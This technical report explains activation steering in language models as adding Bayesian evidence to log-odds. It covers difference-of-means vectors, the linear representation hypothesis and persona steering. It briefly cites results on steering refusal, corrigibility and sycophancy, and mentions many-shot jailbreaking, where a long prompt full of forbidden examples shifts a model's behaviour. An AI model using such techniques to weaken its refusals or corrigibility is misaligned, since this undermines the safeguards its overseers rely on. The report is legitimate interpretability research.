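# Activation steering as Bayesian evidence: when adding a vector to a language model updates its beliefs correctly

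## Steering vectors, log-odds and Bayes' rule

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. The model's trained weights and the prompt stay the same. Since 2023, researchers have used the technique to change the sentiment of a model's text, how often it refuses requests and which personality it displays, among other things.

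One explanation of why this works comes from probability theory. In this explanation, the internal numbers encode probabilities for hidden properties of the text or its speaker ("concepts" from here on), such as whether the writer is pleased or which sort of character is talking. Adding a vector then changes those probabilities as a piece of evidence does in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation. The explanation is attractive partly because statisticians know a lot about adding up evidence, including how it goes wrong, and partly because they use the same arithmetic to pool the forecasts of several experts.

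### From a prompt to a probability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. For the opening "So long and thanks for", the example model in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) assigns 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

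Nearly all current models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of the same textbook. The model looks up a vector for each token in a learned table and adds information about the token's position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", for instance, the vector at "it" may carry information about both "chicken" and "road", since "it" could still refer to either. A feedforward step, a small neural network, then processes each token's vector separately.

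Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an increment and adds it to the running total, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

An activation is the vector $h_\ell$ that a model computes for one token at one layer $\ell$. In GPT-2-XL, a small 2019 model used in early steering work, it has 1,600 entries.

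At the top of the stack the model rescales the last token's activation to a standard spread and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is one score, or logit, for each candidate next token. The softmax function turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is therefore the difference between their logits, $\ln(p_i/p_j) = u_i - u_j$. In the textbook example, "all" is 1.33 times as probable as "the", so its logit is higher by 0.29. Adding 1 to the logit of "all" would multiply its odds relative to every other word by $e$, about 2.72, and raise its probability from 44% to 68%.

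So at the last step, the model's output is exactly additive on a logarithmic scale. That alone does not explain steering, because researchers usually add their vectors in the model's middle layers, with many nonlinear steps still to come, and they target hidden properties such as sentiment, not single words. Even the final rescaling interferes slightly, because doubling every entry of the last activation leaves the output unchanged.

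### Building a steering vector and adding it

Suppose someone wants a model to write more positive film reviews. They gather $N$ positive reviews and $M$ negative ones, run each through the model, and record the activation at a chosen layer. Then they average each set and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h(x_j^{-})$$

This is the difference-of-means vector, in the form used in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), where 50 examples on each side are enough to build it. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the subject of film or the typical length of a review. It leaves what differs between them on average, which is ideally only sentiment.

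The researcher steers the model by replacing the activation $h$ with $h + m\,v$ as the model writes, where $m$ is the steering strength. A negative $m$ steers in the opposite direction. If activations had only two entries, and averaged (3, 1) on the positive reviews and (1, 1) on the negative ones, the steering vector would be (2, 0). At strength 0.5, it would change an activation of (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4), and the later layers would process the new activation as if the prompt had produced it.

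The method took its present form in 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a vector from one pair of prompts by subtracting the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love". When they added this vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs to average out the noise that one pair leaves in the vector.

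The two texts in each of their pairs contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, with one letter matching the target behaviour and the other its opposite. They add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, whereas Turner and colleagues added theirs near the start of the text. Later work has produced more elaborate ways to construct the vector, but the plain difference of means is still used. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as the simpler and well-supported option.

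The method also works on large commercial models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the mean across emotions, and removed some components that also varied in emotionally neutral text. The vector for "sad" raised the logits of "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

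### Evidence as addition

The odds of a claim with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, in units called nats. A probability of 50% is 0 nats, 95% is +2.94 and 5% is −2.94. The log-odds approach infinity as the probability approaches 100%, and minus infinity as it approaches 0%.

Bayes' rule is simplest on this scale. For a concept $c$, its absence $c'$ and an observation $x$,

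$$\ln\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The left side is the log-odds after the observation. The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds before the observation. The last term is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is if the concept holds than if it does not. Log-odds of $L$ correspond to a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-L})$.

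Suppose only 5% of a magazine's film reviews are favourable, so the prior log-odds of a favourable review are −2.944 nats. One review opens with the critic booking a second viewing, which is about 20 times as likely if the critic liked the film as if they did not. A ratio of 20 is 2.996 nats of evidence. Adding this to the prior gives about 0.05 nats, which is a probability of 51%. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 20 gives the same answer, 20 to 19.

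Each further observation of the same strength adds another 3 nats to the log-odds, provided it is independent of the others given the critic's opinion. The resulting change in probability can be large or small, depending on the starting probability.

| Log-odds (nats) | Probability | Gain from the last 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| −5.94 | 0.3% | |
| −2.94 | 5% | about 5 points |
| 0.06 | 51% | 46 points |
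| 3.06 | 95.5% | 44 points |
| 6.06 | 99.8% | 4 points |

The curve of probability against evidence is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at one quarter when $p$ is 50%. An extra tenth of a nat of evidence therefore raises the probability by about 2.5 percentage points at 50%, but by only about half a point at 5%.

Percentages can mislead about steering for the same reason. Panickssery and colleagues report the probability Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer that matched each behaviour, averaged over 50 test questions. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to let developers change the model, the probability was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at strength +1 and 0.45 at −1. In log-odds, that is a rise of 1.30 nats and a fall of only 0.48. For refusal the fall was larger, at 1.02 nats against a rise of 0.55. The vector for sycophancy,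 or telling users what they want to hear, lowered the probability slightly whether it was added or subtracted.

If steering added a fixed number of nats to the log-odds, the steps up and down should be equal. These figures cannot settle whether it does, because the log-odds of an average probability are not the average of the log-odds, and a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce unequal steps from equal shifts. The sycophancy result is harder to explain this way, because steering in either direction lowered the average, and a uniform shift would lower it in only one.

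The Claude results are easier to convert to log-odds. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. A difference in Elo ratings is log-odds in other units, and in the conventional version 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the conventional scale, those are shifts of about +1.2 and −1.7 nats.

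### What "belief" and "calibration" mean

A model's "belief" in a concept is a probability that researchers read from the model's answers or from a classifier trained on its activations. Using the word does not imply that the model is conscious. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise say that their emotion vectors do not imply subjective experience.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, infer a model's belief in a persona from its answers. They ask the model whether a given statement is something it would say, and record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Each persona they test, such as psychopathy, has 1,000 such statements. "Yes" is the in-character answer for half of them and "No" for the other half, so a general lean towards "Yes" isn't counted as belief in the persona. They then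 treat the probability of the in-character answer as the model's probability for the persona. This assumption seems reasonable for short answers of this kind, though a model trained never to endorse cruelty might answer "No" for reasons that have little to do with which persona its activations encode.

A model's beliefs can also be read from its activations. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) fed a model stories one sentence at a time and asked after each sentence how happy the story was, from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. They also trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of an activation's entries, to predict those ratings from activations recorded while the model processed the story without the question. The probes predicted the ratings well, so the information was present before the model was asked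 for it. A rating is not quite a probability, because a 5 could reflect either confidence that the story is bittersweet or an even split between joyful and miserable. The Yes/No measure therefore fits Bayes' rule more directly.

Such a probability can be judged by its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days, the forecaster is calibrated at that level if it rains on about 70 of them, and overconfident if it rains on only 55. A calibrated forecaster can still lack skill. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces 30% every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

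The reference that probabilities should match can be something other than the facts about the world. *Stories in Space* calibrates its probes by fitting them to the model's own ratings, so the probes reflect the model's judgments about the stories whether or not those judgments are correct.

Steering can follow the arithmetic of Bayes' rule and still make a model badly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns each of a thousand reviews a 5% chance of being favourable, and 50 of them are. If someone adds a steering vector that raises the log-odds of "favourable" by 3 nats, the model assigns each review a 51% chance, but still only 50 are favourable. Bayes' rule prescribes exactly this update for 3 nats of evidence, but here there was no evidence. The update would have been correct only if whoever chose the vector knew something about those reviews that the model had not taken into account, and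 knew that it amounted to 3 nats of evidence.

This report examines the claim that adding a vector to a model's activations adds a fixed number of nats to the model's log-odds for a concept. In the belief-dynamics paper, Bigelow and colleagues derive this claim from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. They give the shift as $a \cdot m$, where $m$ is the steering strength and $a$ is a constant estimated from the model's behaviour. Doubling the strength should double the shift, reversing its sign should reverse the shift, and the shift should be the same size on every prompt. The same 3-nat shift would raise a concept's probability from 5% to 51% on one prompt and from 51% to 95% on another, and would barely change it on a prompt where the model was already nearly certain.

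## Whether activations encode log-probabilities of concepts

Steering can add a fixed number of nats to a concept's log-odds only if the activations already encode those log-odds in a form that addition can change. The softmax guarantees this only for the odds between candidate next words. For hidden properties, such as a critic's opinion, the claim depends on a theory of how text is generated. Under that theory, the final activation is approximately a weighted sum of log-posteriors, which are the logarithms of concepts' probabilities given the prompt.

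### Concepts as directions

The theory is related to the linear representation hypothesis but is more exact. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the current use of that term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They count 5 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The observation behind the hypothesis is older. In word vectors from 2013, subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man".

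The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept has a direction, is false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Steering relies on the weak version, that some concepts have a direction, and the concept being steered must be one of them. The evidence for this varies by concept. Researchers found a direction for the relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in text, but in the same models they found none for the relation between companies and their chief executives.

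Whether a linear probe finds a concept can also depend on how the concept is described. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on Othello moves. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Someone who tried only the first pair might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

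### Why word pairs give parallel directions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three claims that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that the differences within word pairs such as man/woman and king/queen point in the same direction. The second is that a weighted sum of an activation's entries gives a concept's log-odds. The third is that adding a vector to an activation changes the concept. The paper uses the softmax to connect the three claims.

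Let $f(x)$ be the final activation for a prompt $x$, after the last rescaling, and let $g(y)$ be the output matrix's row for token $y$. The logit of $y$ is $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, so

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{queen})-g(\text{king})\big)$$

Suppose "queen" and "king" differ only in gender. A prompt that makes a female referent more likely should then raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by as much as it raises those of "woman" over "man", so the difference between the two log-odds is the same for every prompt. If prompts produce activations that vary in every direction, this requires $g(\text{queen})-g(\text{king})$ to equal $g(\text{woman})-g(\text{man})$. If one pair's log-odds change more than the other's by a fixed factor, the two vector differences have different lengths but remain parallel.

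Adding a vector $v$ to $f(x)$ therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount on every prompt. The odds between English and French words don't change if $v$ is perpendicular to the differences between those words' vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property of not affecting other concepts "causal selectivity".

The length of $v$ does not by itself determine the number of nats, because stretching all the activations and shrinking the token vectors to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged. Park and colleagues choose among these equivalent versions with a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They found this pattern in Llama 2 7B, though Lee and colleagues point out that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

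The argument also requires pairs of words whose odds depend only on the concept being measured. "Queen" and "king" differ in gender, but in a text about chess the odds between them depend on the state of the game. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes the general objection that one pair of tokens can stand for several concepts, and adds that the method covers only two-valued concepts with single-token examples. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. These concepts are all still properties of the next word, unlike a speaker's persona or mood.

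### A model in which hidden concepts produce the text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from hidden concepts instead. In their model of text, the world first draws a configuration $z$, a list that gives each concept one of a finite set of values: the language is French, the tense is past, the writer is pleased. The configuration then produces both the prompt $x$ and the next token $y$:

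$$p(x,y)=\sum_z p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(z)$$

The concepts may depend on one another in any way. The strong assumption is that the prompt and the next token are independent once $z$ is known, so the concepts must capture everything in the prompt that helps predict the next token. If a text gives a telephone number and later repeats it, the digits have to count as concepts. A complete list would be much longer than the examples suggest, and much of it would be things people don't usually call concepts.

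The derivation assumes that training has succeeded completely, so the model's probabilities are the true ones. Then $f(x)\cdot g(y)-\ln Z(x)=\ln p(y\mid x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum in the softmax's denominator. Bayes' rule gives, for any configuration $z$,

$$\ln p(y\mid x)=\ln p(z\mid x)+\ln p(y\mid z)-\ln p(z\mid x,y)$$

The log-posterior is the first term on the right. Because the equation holds for every $z$, it also holds for a weighted average over all of them, and Liu and colleagues weight each $z$ by its probability given the token alone, $p(z\mid y)$. They then subtract the same equation for a reference token $y_0$, which removes $Z(x)$:

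$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=\sum_z\big[p(z\mid y)-p(z\mid y_0)\big]\ln p(z\mid x)+\text{constant}-r_y(x)$$

The constant does not depend on the prompt, and the remainder $r_y(x)$ collects the terms in $\ln p(z\mid x,y)$. Each token gives one such equation, and as many suitable tokens as $f(x)$ has entries (4,096 in Llama 2 7B) are enough to determine $f(x)$. Apart from the remainder, $f(x)$ is a fixed matrix times the list of log-posteriors, plus a fixed vector. Training on next-token prediction pushes the final activation towards this form, to the extent that the assumptions hold and the remainder is small.

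That list has one entry for every configuration, and 27 yes/no concepts have about 134 million configurations. The probability of a single concept is the sum of the probabilities of many configurations, so its log-posterior is generally not a weighted sum of their log-probabilities.

### The log-posterior theorem

A follow-up by much of the same group deals with single concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, keep the model of text and prove that, under three conditions,

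$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\ln p(z_1\mid x);\ \dots;\ \ln p(z_\ell\mid x)\big]+b$$

Here the list contains one log-posterior for each value of each concept, so 27 yes/no concepts need only 54 entries. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every prompt.

The first condition, diversity, is that the vocabulary must contain enough tokens whose vectors $g(y)$ differ in independent ways to solve the equations for $f(x)$. This condition seems to hold, since Liu and colleagues found tokens that cover almost every dimension in three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models.

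The next condition, informational sufficiency, requires that the prompt leave almost no doubt about any of the concepts. Otherwise, the separate log-posteriors may not add up to the joint one. Suppose a review opens with "Oh wonderful, another three-hour epic", and the writer is either sincere and pleased or sarcastic and displeased, with equal probability. Sarcasm and displeasure then each have a probability of 50%. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives each of the four combinations 25%, although two of them are impossible. The product is wrong because the two concepts depend on each other, and this dependence disappears when the prompt settles both.

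The third condition, regularity, limits how much a single token can reveal about the concepts. Swapping the next token for another should hardly change what the token alone implies about them, and the permitted change shrinks as the prompt becomes more conclusive. Liu and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that each token bears on only a few concepts.

If the theorem holds, the effect of addition follows in one line. Let $u$ be a list of changes in nats, one for each log-posterior. Then

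$$f(x)+A\,u\approx A\,\big([\ln p(z\mid x)]+u\big)+b$$

The new activation corresponds to the old log-posteriors plus $u$. The new probabilities may not sum to 1, but renormalising them only subtracts the same constant from all of a concept's log-posteriors, and $A$ maps such a shift to zero. In this sense, steering would change the model's beliefs in the same way as evidence of strength $u$.

Liu and colleagues (2025) show that vectors made by subtracting activations have this form. If two prompts differ in only one concept, their activations differ by $A$ times the change in that concept's log-posteriors. The size of that change depends on the probabilities the model assigns on each prompt. If it gives the concept a probability of 98% on one prompt and 2% on the other, the log-odds are +3.9 and −3.9, so the difference vector corresponds to a 7.8-nat change in log-odds.

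Inferring the evidence from a vector is less reliable, because when there are more log-posteriors than entries in $f(x)$, many different lists $u$ produce the same vector. For example, the same vector could result from adding 3 nats to "pleased" or from adding small amounts to a thousand other concepts.

### How much certainty the theorem needs

Steering is a poor fit for the theorem's second condition, which is that entropy is near zero. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a yes/no concept it peaks at 1 bit when the probability is 50%. The 3-nat shift that raises the probability of a favourable review from 5% to 51% therefore raises the entropy from 0.29 bits to almost 1 bit, far from the near-zero value the theorem assumes.

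Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this entropy with linear probes on 27 concepts. It was typically 0.1–0.3 bits in the smallest Pythia model and mostly below 0.15 bits (about 98% confidence) in the two larger ones. Their test inputs were single words such as "actor" and "actress", which leave little doubt about the concept, so the result does not cover ambiguous prompts. The condition also applies to all the concepts jointly, and the entropies of 27 independent concepts at 0.1 bits each would add up to 2.7 bits.

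A similar check in Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a less favorable result. They converted the outputs of 27 probes into shares that sum to 1, and used one minus the largest share as a proxy for uncertainty. Even at the 5th percentile, among the most clear-cut inputs, this proxy was 0.747. They describe that value as small, but their approximation requires one near zero. Their estimate of the remainder stays below 0.09 mainly because the logarithm of 0.747 is only −0.29. If the uncertainty were 0.001, the same differences between tokens would give estimates of up to 2.

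The 2026 proof also has a gap. Liu and colleagues use the regularity condition to show that the remainder shrinks to zero, but their bound applies equally to the weighted log-posteriors that the theorem keeps. Both vanish in the limit, and the proof does not establish that the remainder is small compared with those log-posteriors.

A small example shows where the approximation works. It has one concept, whether the critic is pleased, and two possible next words, "superb" and "dreary". A pleased critic writes "superb" 9 times as often as "dreary" in one case and 999 times as often in the other, and a displeased critic does the reverse. The softmax makes the final activation encode the log-odds of the two words exactly, so the approximation works to the extent that these follow the log-odds of the concept.

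| Log-odds that the critic is pleased (nats) | Log-odds of "superb" over "dreary", ratio 9 | Log-odds of "superb" over "dreary", ratio 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.98 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 5.66 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 6.79 |

With the weaker words, the activation levels off as the model becomes sure. It stays below $\ln 9$, or 2.20 nats, because even a pleased critic sometimes writes "dreary". If both critics were equally common to begin with, the term that the theorem keeps is 0.8 times the concept's log-odds. When the log-odds are 1 nat, this term is 0.80 and the activation is 0.78, but at 6 nats the term is 4.80 and the activation is only 2.18. So for a single concept, the approximation is accurate when the model is uncertain about the prompt but fails when it is nearly certain.

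With the stronger words, the activation follows the concept's log-odds closely up to about 6 nats. These words violate the regularity condition almost as much as possible, since each one nearly determines the concept by itself. This is close to a case where the 2025 theorem is exact, in which the prompt and the next token together fully determine the configuration.

The interpretation of activations as log-posteriors is therefore best supported for concepts that the next word reveals, such as the language the word is in. For these concepts, it holds even when the prompt is ambiguous. It is less well supported for opinions and personas, which usually have only a slight influence on any one word.

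### Tests on real models

Both papers rely on a benchmark from Park and colleagues with 27 concepts. The benchmark represents each concept with 4 to 228 pairs of words that differ in that concept. Examples from different concepts are (accept, accepts), (actor, actress) and (April, avril).

For each of 27 concepts, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed an average difference vector and separately trained a linear classifier. Under their theory, a classifier's weights should align with the difference vector of its own concept and not with those of the other 26. They found this pattern in Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 models. The pattern also held when they computed the difference vectors from half of the pairs and trained the classifiers on the other half.

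This is good evidence that the concepts have directions, but little evidence that activations encode their log-probabilities. If two groups of activations are spread evenly around their averages, the best linear classifier points along the difference between the averages, whatever the activations encode. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives another explanation for the directions, attributing them to the softmax objective together with the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to settle on particular solutions among the many that fit the data.

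Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) also extracts concepts without labels. The natural alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary, in the hope that each vector stands for one concept. A value of 0 in a sparse autoencoder means that the concept is absent, whereas a log-posterior of 0 means that its probability is 1. ConCA therefore uses a function resembling the exponential to turn its log-posteriors into something like probabilities before applying its preference for few active concepts.

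Liu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of network on final-layer activations from 200 million tokens of text. They then matched each of the 27 concepts to one of 32,768 learned features and measured how strongly the feature correlated with a supervised linear probe for the concept.

| Model | ConCA, layer normalisation | ConCA, batch normalisation | Sparse autoencoder, p-annealing | Sparse autoencoder, top-k |
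|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The best version of ConCA scores highest on every model. But the two ConCA columns use the same theory and differ only in how the network rescales its values, and the batch-normalised version roughly ties with the better autoencoder. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the rescaling. The true exponential gave correlations of 0.70–0.71 when Liu and colleagues limited the activations to a range where it is stable, against 0.73 for the smoother substitute they normally use on unrestricted activations. If the learned features were log-posteriors, one would expect the true exponential to do at least as well.

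The probe is also a weak ground truth, because it is a linear function of the same activations. The correlation shows that two linear readings agree, but neither independently measures the model's probability for the concept.

The gains were smaller on practical tasks. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on the extracted features for 113 two-way classification datasets, using 4 to 128 examples for each. ConCA often scored higher than the autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better on nearly all of 8 further datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they had been translated or had names changed.

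A synthetic experiment gives more direct evidence about the step from configurations to single concepts. Five yes/no concepts have 32 configurations but only 10 separate log-posteriors. Linear probes still recovered the concepts with 92% accuracy from a network with a 10-entry representation, so a separate dimension for each configuration was unnecessary.

### Middle layers, and what the model uses

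All of these derivations apply only to the final activation, because it is the only one the model turns into log-probabilities by a single matrix multiplication. Liu and colleagues (2025) state this limit, and Lee and colleagues criticise using such results to justify claims about earlier layers. In the studies they survey, both probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the final layer.

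A plausible reason is that the final layer's activation at a token is used only to predict the next token, while activations in earlier layers also supply information to later tokens through attention. A concept that matters for the rest of the paragraph but not for the next word therefore need not appear in the final layer. The theory could then be exactly right about the final layer and still fail to describe persona steering in the middle layers.

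A vector added in a middle layer reaches the final activation because each layer adds its output to a running total. If the vector didn't change the later layers' outputs, it would arrive unchanged except for the final rescaling, and the theorem would apply. In practice, it does change those outputs, and not necessarily linearly.

A probe can also find a direction for a concept that later layers don't use, and adding a vector along that direction would do nothing. Other directions do affect the output: when researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's output shifted towards the bridge. That demonstration didn't measure the effect in nats. The experiments in both of Liu's papers read out concepts or reconstruct whole activations. None of them adds a concept's vector to a language model to test whether the log-odds change by the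 predicted amount.

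## How adding a vector shifts the odds, and whether that is evidence or a prior

A linear probe is enough to predict the size of the shift. Suppose a probe with weights $w$ and constant $k$ gives a concept's log-odds from the activation $h$ at some layer, as $w\cdot h+k$. After steering with a vector $v$ at strength $m$, the log-odds are

$$w\cdot(h+m\,v)+k=(w\cdot h+k)+m\,(w\cdot v)$$

The last term does not contain $h$. Whatever the prompt, steering adds $m\,(w\cdot v)$ nats.

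Suppose we steer the two-entry activations from earlier with the vector (2, 0), and the probe has weights of (1.5, −0.2) and a constant of −3. An activation of (1.5, 4) then has log-odds of −1.55, or a probability of 18%. Steering at strength 0.5 moves it to (2.5, 4), where the log-odds are −0.05, or 49%. The shift is 1.5 nats and would be the same from any other starting point. Only the component of $v$ along $w$ changes the log-odds, so a vector perpendicular to $w$ has no effect on them, however long it is.

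This algebra applies to a real model only if two conditions hold. The probe has to give the right log-odds at the steered activation, even though its training data may contain nothing similar. The later layers also have to respond to the change as the probe does.

Bigelow and colleagues reach the same formula under narrower assumptions. They assume that concept directions are nearly perpendicular to one another and that the probe's weights point along the concept's direction, so $w\cdot v$ becomes the squared length of the vector. A vector computed from data only approximates the concept's direction, so they estimate the shift from the model's answers instead.

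### How many nats a difference of means adds

For a difference-of-means vector, the shift has a simple form if activations scatter in the same way for both kinds of text. Let the activations of texts with the concept follow a normal distribution around $\mu_1$, and those of texts without it a normal distribution around $\mu_0$. Both have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The steering vector is $v=\mu_1-\mu_0$. The evidence that an activation provides about the concept is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

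$$\ln\frac{p(h\mid c)}{p(h\mid c')}=v^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Big(h-\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\Big)$$

The squared terms in $h$ cancel because the covariances are equal. A linear probe is therefore exact in this case, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}v$, and adding $v$ once adds

$$v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v=D^2$$

nats. Here $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means, which is their separation in standard deviations, with an allowance for entries that vary together.

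An activation halfway between the means is not evidence for or against the concept. The log-likelihood ratio is $-D^2/2$ nats for the average text without the concept and $+D^2/2$ for the average text with it, so steering at strength 1 moves the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. If $D^2$ is 9, the log-likelihood ratio rises from −4.5 to +4.5, which multiplies the odds by $e^9$, about 8,100. With equal priors, the probability of the concept rises from 1.1% to 98.9%.

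An odds factor of 8,100 corresponds to two clouds of activations that overlap enough for the best linear classifier to get 6.7% of cases wrong. A 1% error rate would imply a $D^2$ of 21.6 and an odds factor of more than 2 billion. Measured shifts in behaviour are much smaller. The corrigibility vector of Panickssery and colleagues moved Llama 2 13B's average answer by 1.30 nats at strength 1. The formula gives that figure only if the best classifier is wrong 28% of the time, and linear classifiers usually separate contrasting sets of prompts much better than that. Probably only a fraction of the nats that a probe measures in a middle layer reach the model's answer.

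The Gaussian case also gives a reason to prefer the difference of means to the probe's own weights as a steering vector. Adding the difference of means shifts the distribution of activations for texts without the concept exactly onto the distribution for texts with it, so the later layers receive the kind of activations they normally process. A vector of the same length along the probe's weights can raise the probe's log odds more, but it shifts the distribution to a place where neither kind of text is centred. Suppose the two entries of an activation vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4, and the means differ by (2, 2). Adding that difference raises the log odds by 5 nats, while the vector along the probe's weights raises them by 5.8.

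The result of the subtraction depends on the comparison set. *understanding counterbalancing subtractions*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which subtracting the average over stories on many themes from the average over stories about sports leaves only the sports part. When Turner and colleagues subtracted "Hate" from "Love", the resulting vector contrasted love with hate. In the Gaussian case, adding such a vector raises the log odds of love against hate by $D^2$ nats. If neutral text is halfway between the two, the log odds of love against neutral rise by $D^2/2$ nats, and those of hate against neutral fall by the same amount.

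If the clouds have different shapes, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the size of the shift depends on where the activation starts.

### Steering and examples in one equation

To measure the shift in a real model, Bigelow and colleagues compared it with the effect of examples in the prompt. Each example is a question followed by an answer in the character of some persona. A model that has a few dozen of them in its prompt starts to answer the next question in character too, although nobody has changed its weights. This is in-context learning. Bigelow and colleagues propose that the log-odds of the persona are

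$$\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $b$ is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and it is strongly negative for a persona that the model has learned to disown. Steering adds $a$ nats per unit of strength. The first example adds $\gamma$ nats, and $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how quickly further examples lose their force.

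In the simplest Bayesian account, an in-character answer is certain if the speaker has the persona and less likely otherwise, so every example would add the same number of nats and the total would grow in proportion to $N$. Language models learn more slowly than this. Research on many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour, found that a model's loss on the next example falls as a power of the number of examples before it. Loss here is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. Bigelow and colleagues apply the same power law to the evidence, so that example number $n$ contributes an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Adding up $N$ such contributions gives roughly $N^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$, and $\gamma$ absorbs the constant.

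That step is loose, because loss can fall even when evidence grows linearly with the number of examples. Suppose an in-character answer has probability 1 under the persona and 0.5 without it. Each example then provides 0.69 nats of evidence for the persona, no matter how many came before. An ideal Bayesian's loss on the next answer still falls towards zero, because the Bayesian comes to expect in-character answers. The exponent is better understood as describing what models do, and for independent examples any $\alpha$ above 0 departs from Bayes' rule.

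To illustrate how the terms combine, let $b=-4$, $a=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, which are invented values. The log-odds are then $m-4+\sqrt N$, which gives the following probabilities of an in-character answer.

| Examples in the prompt | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
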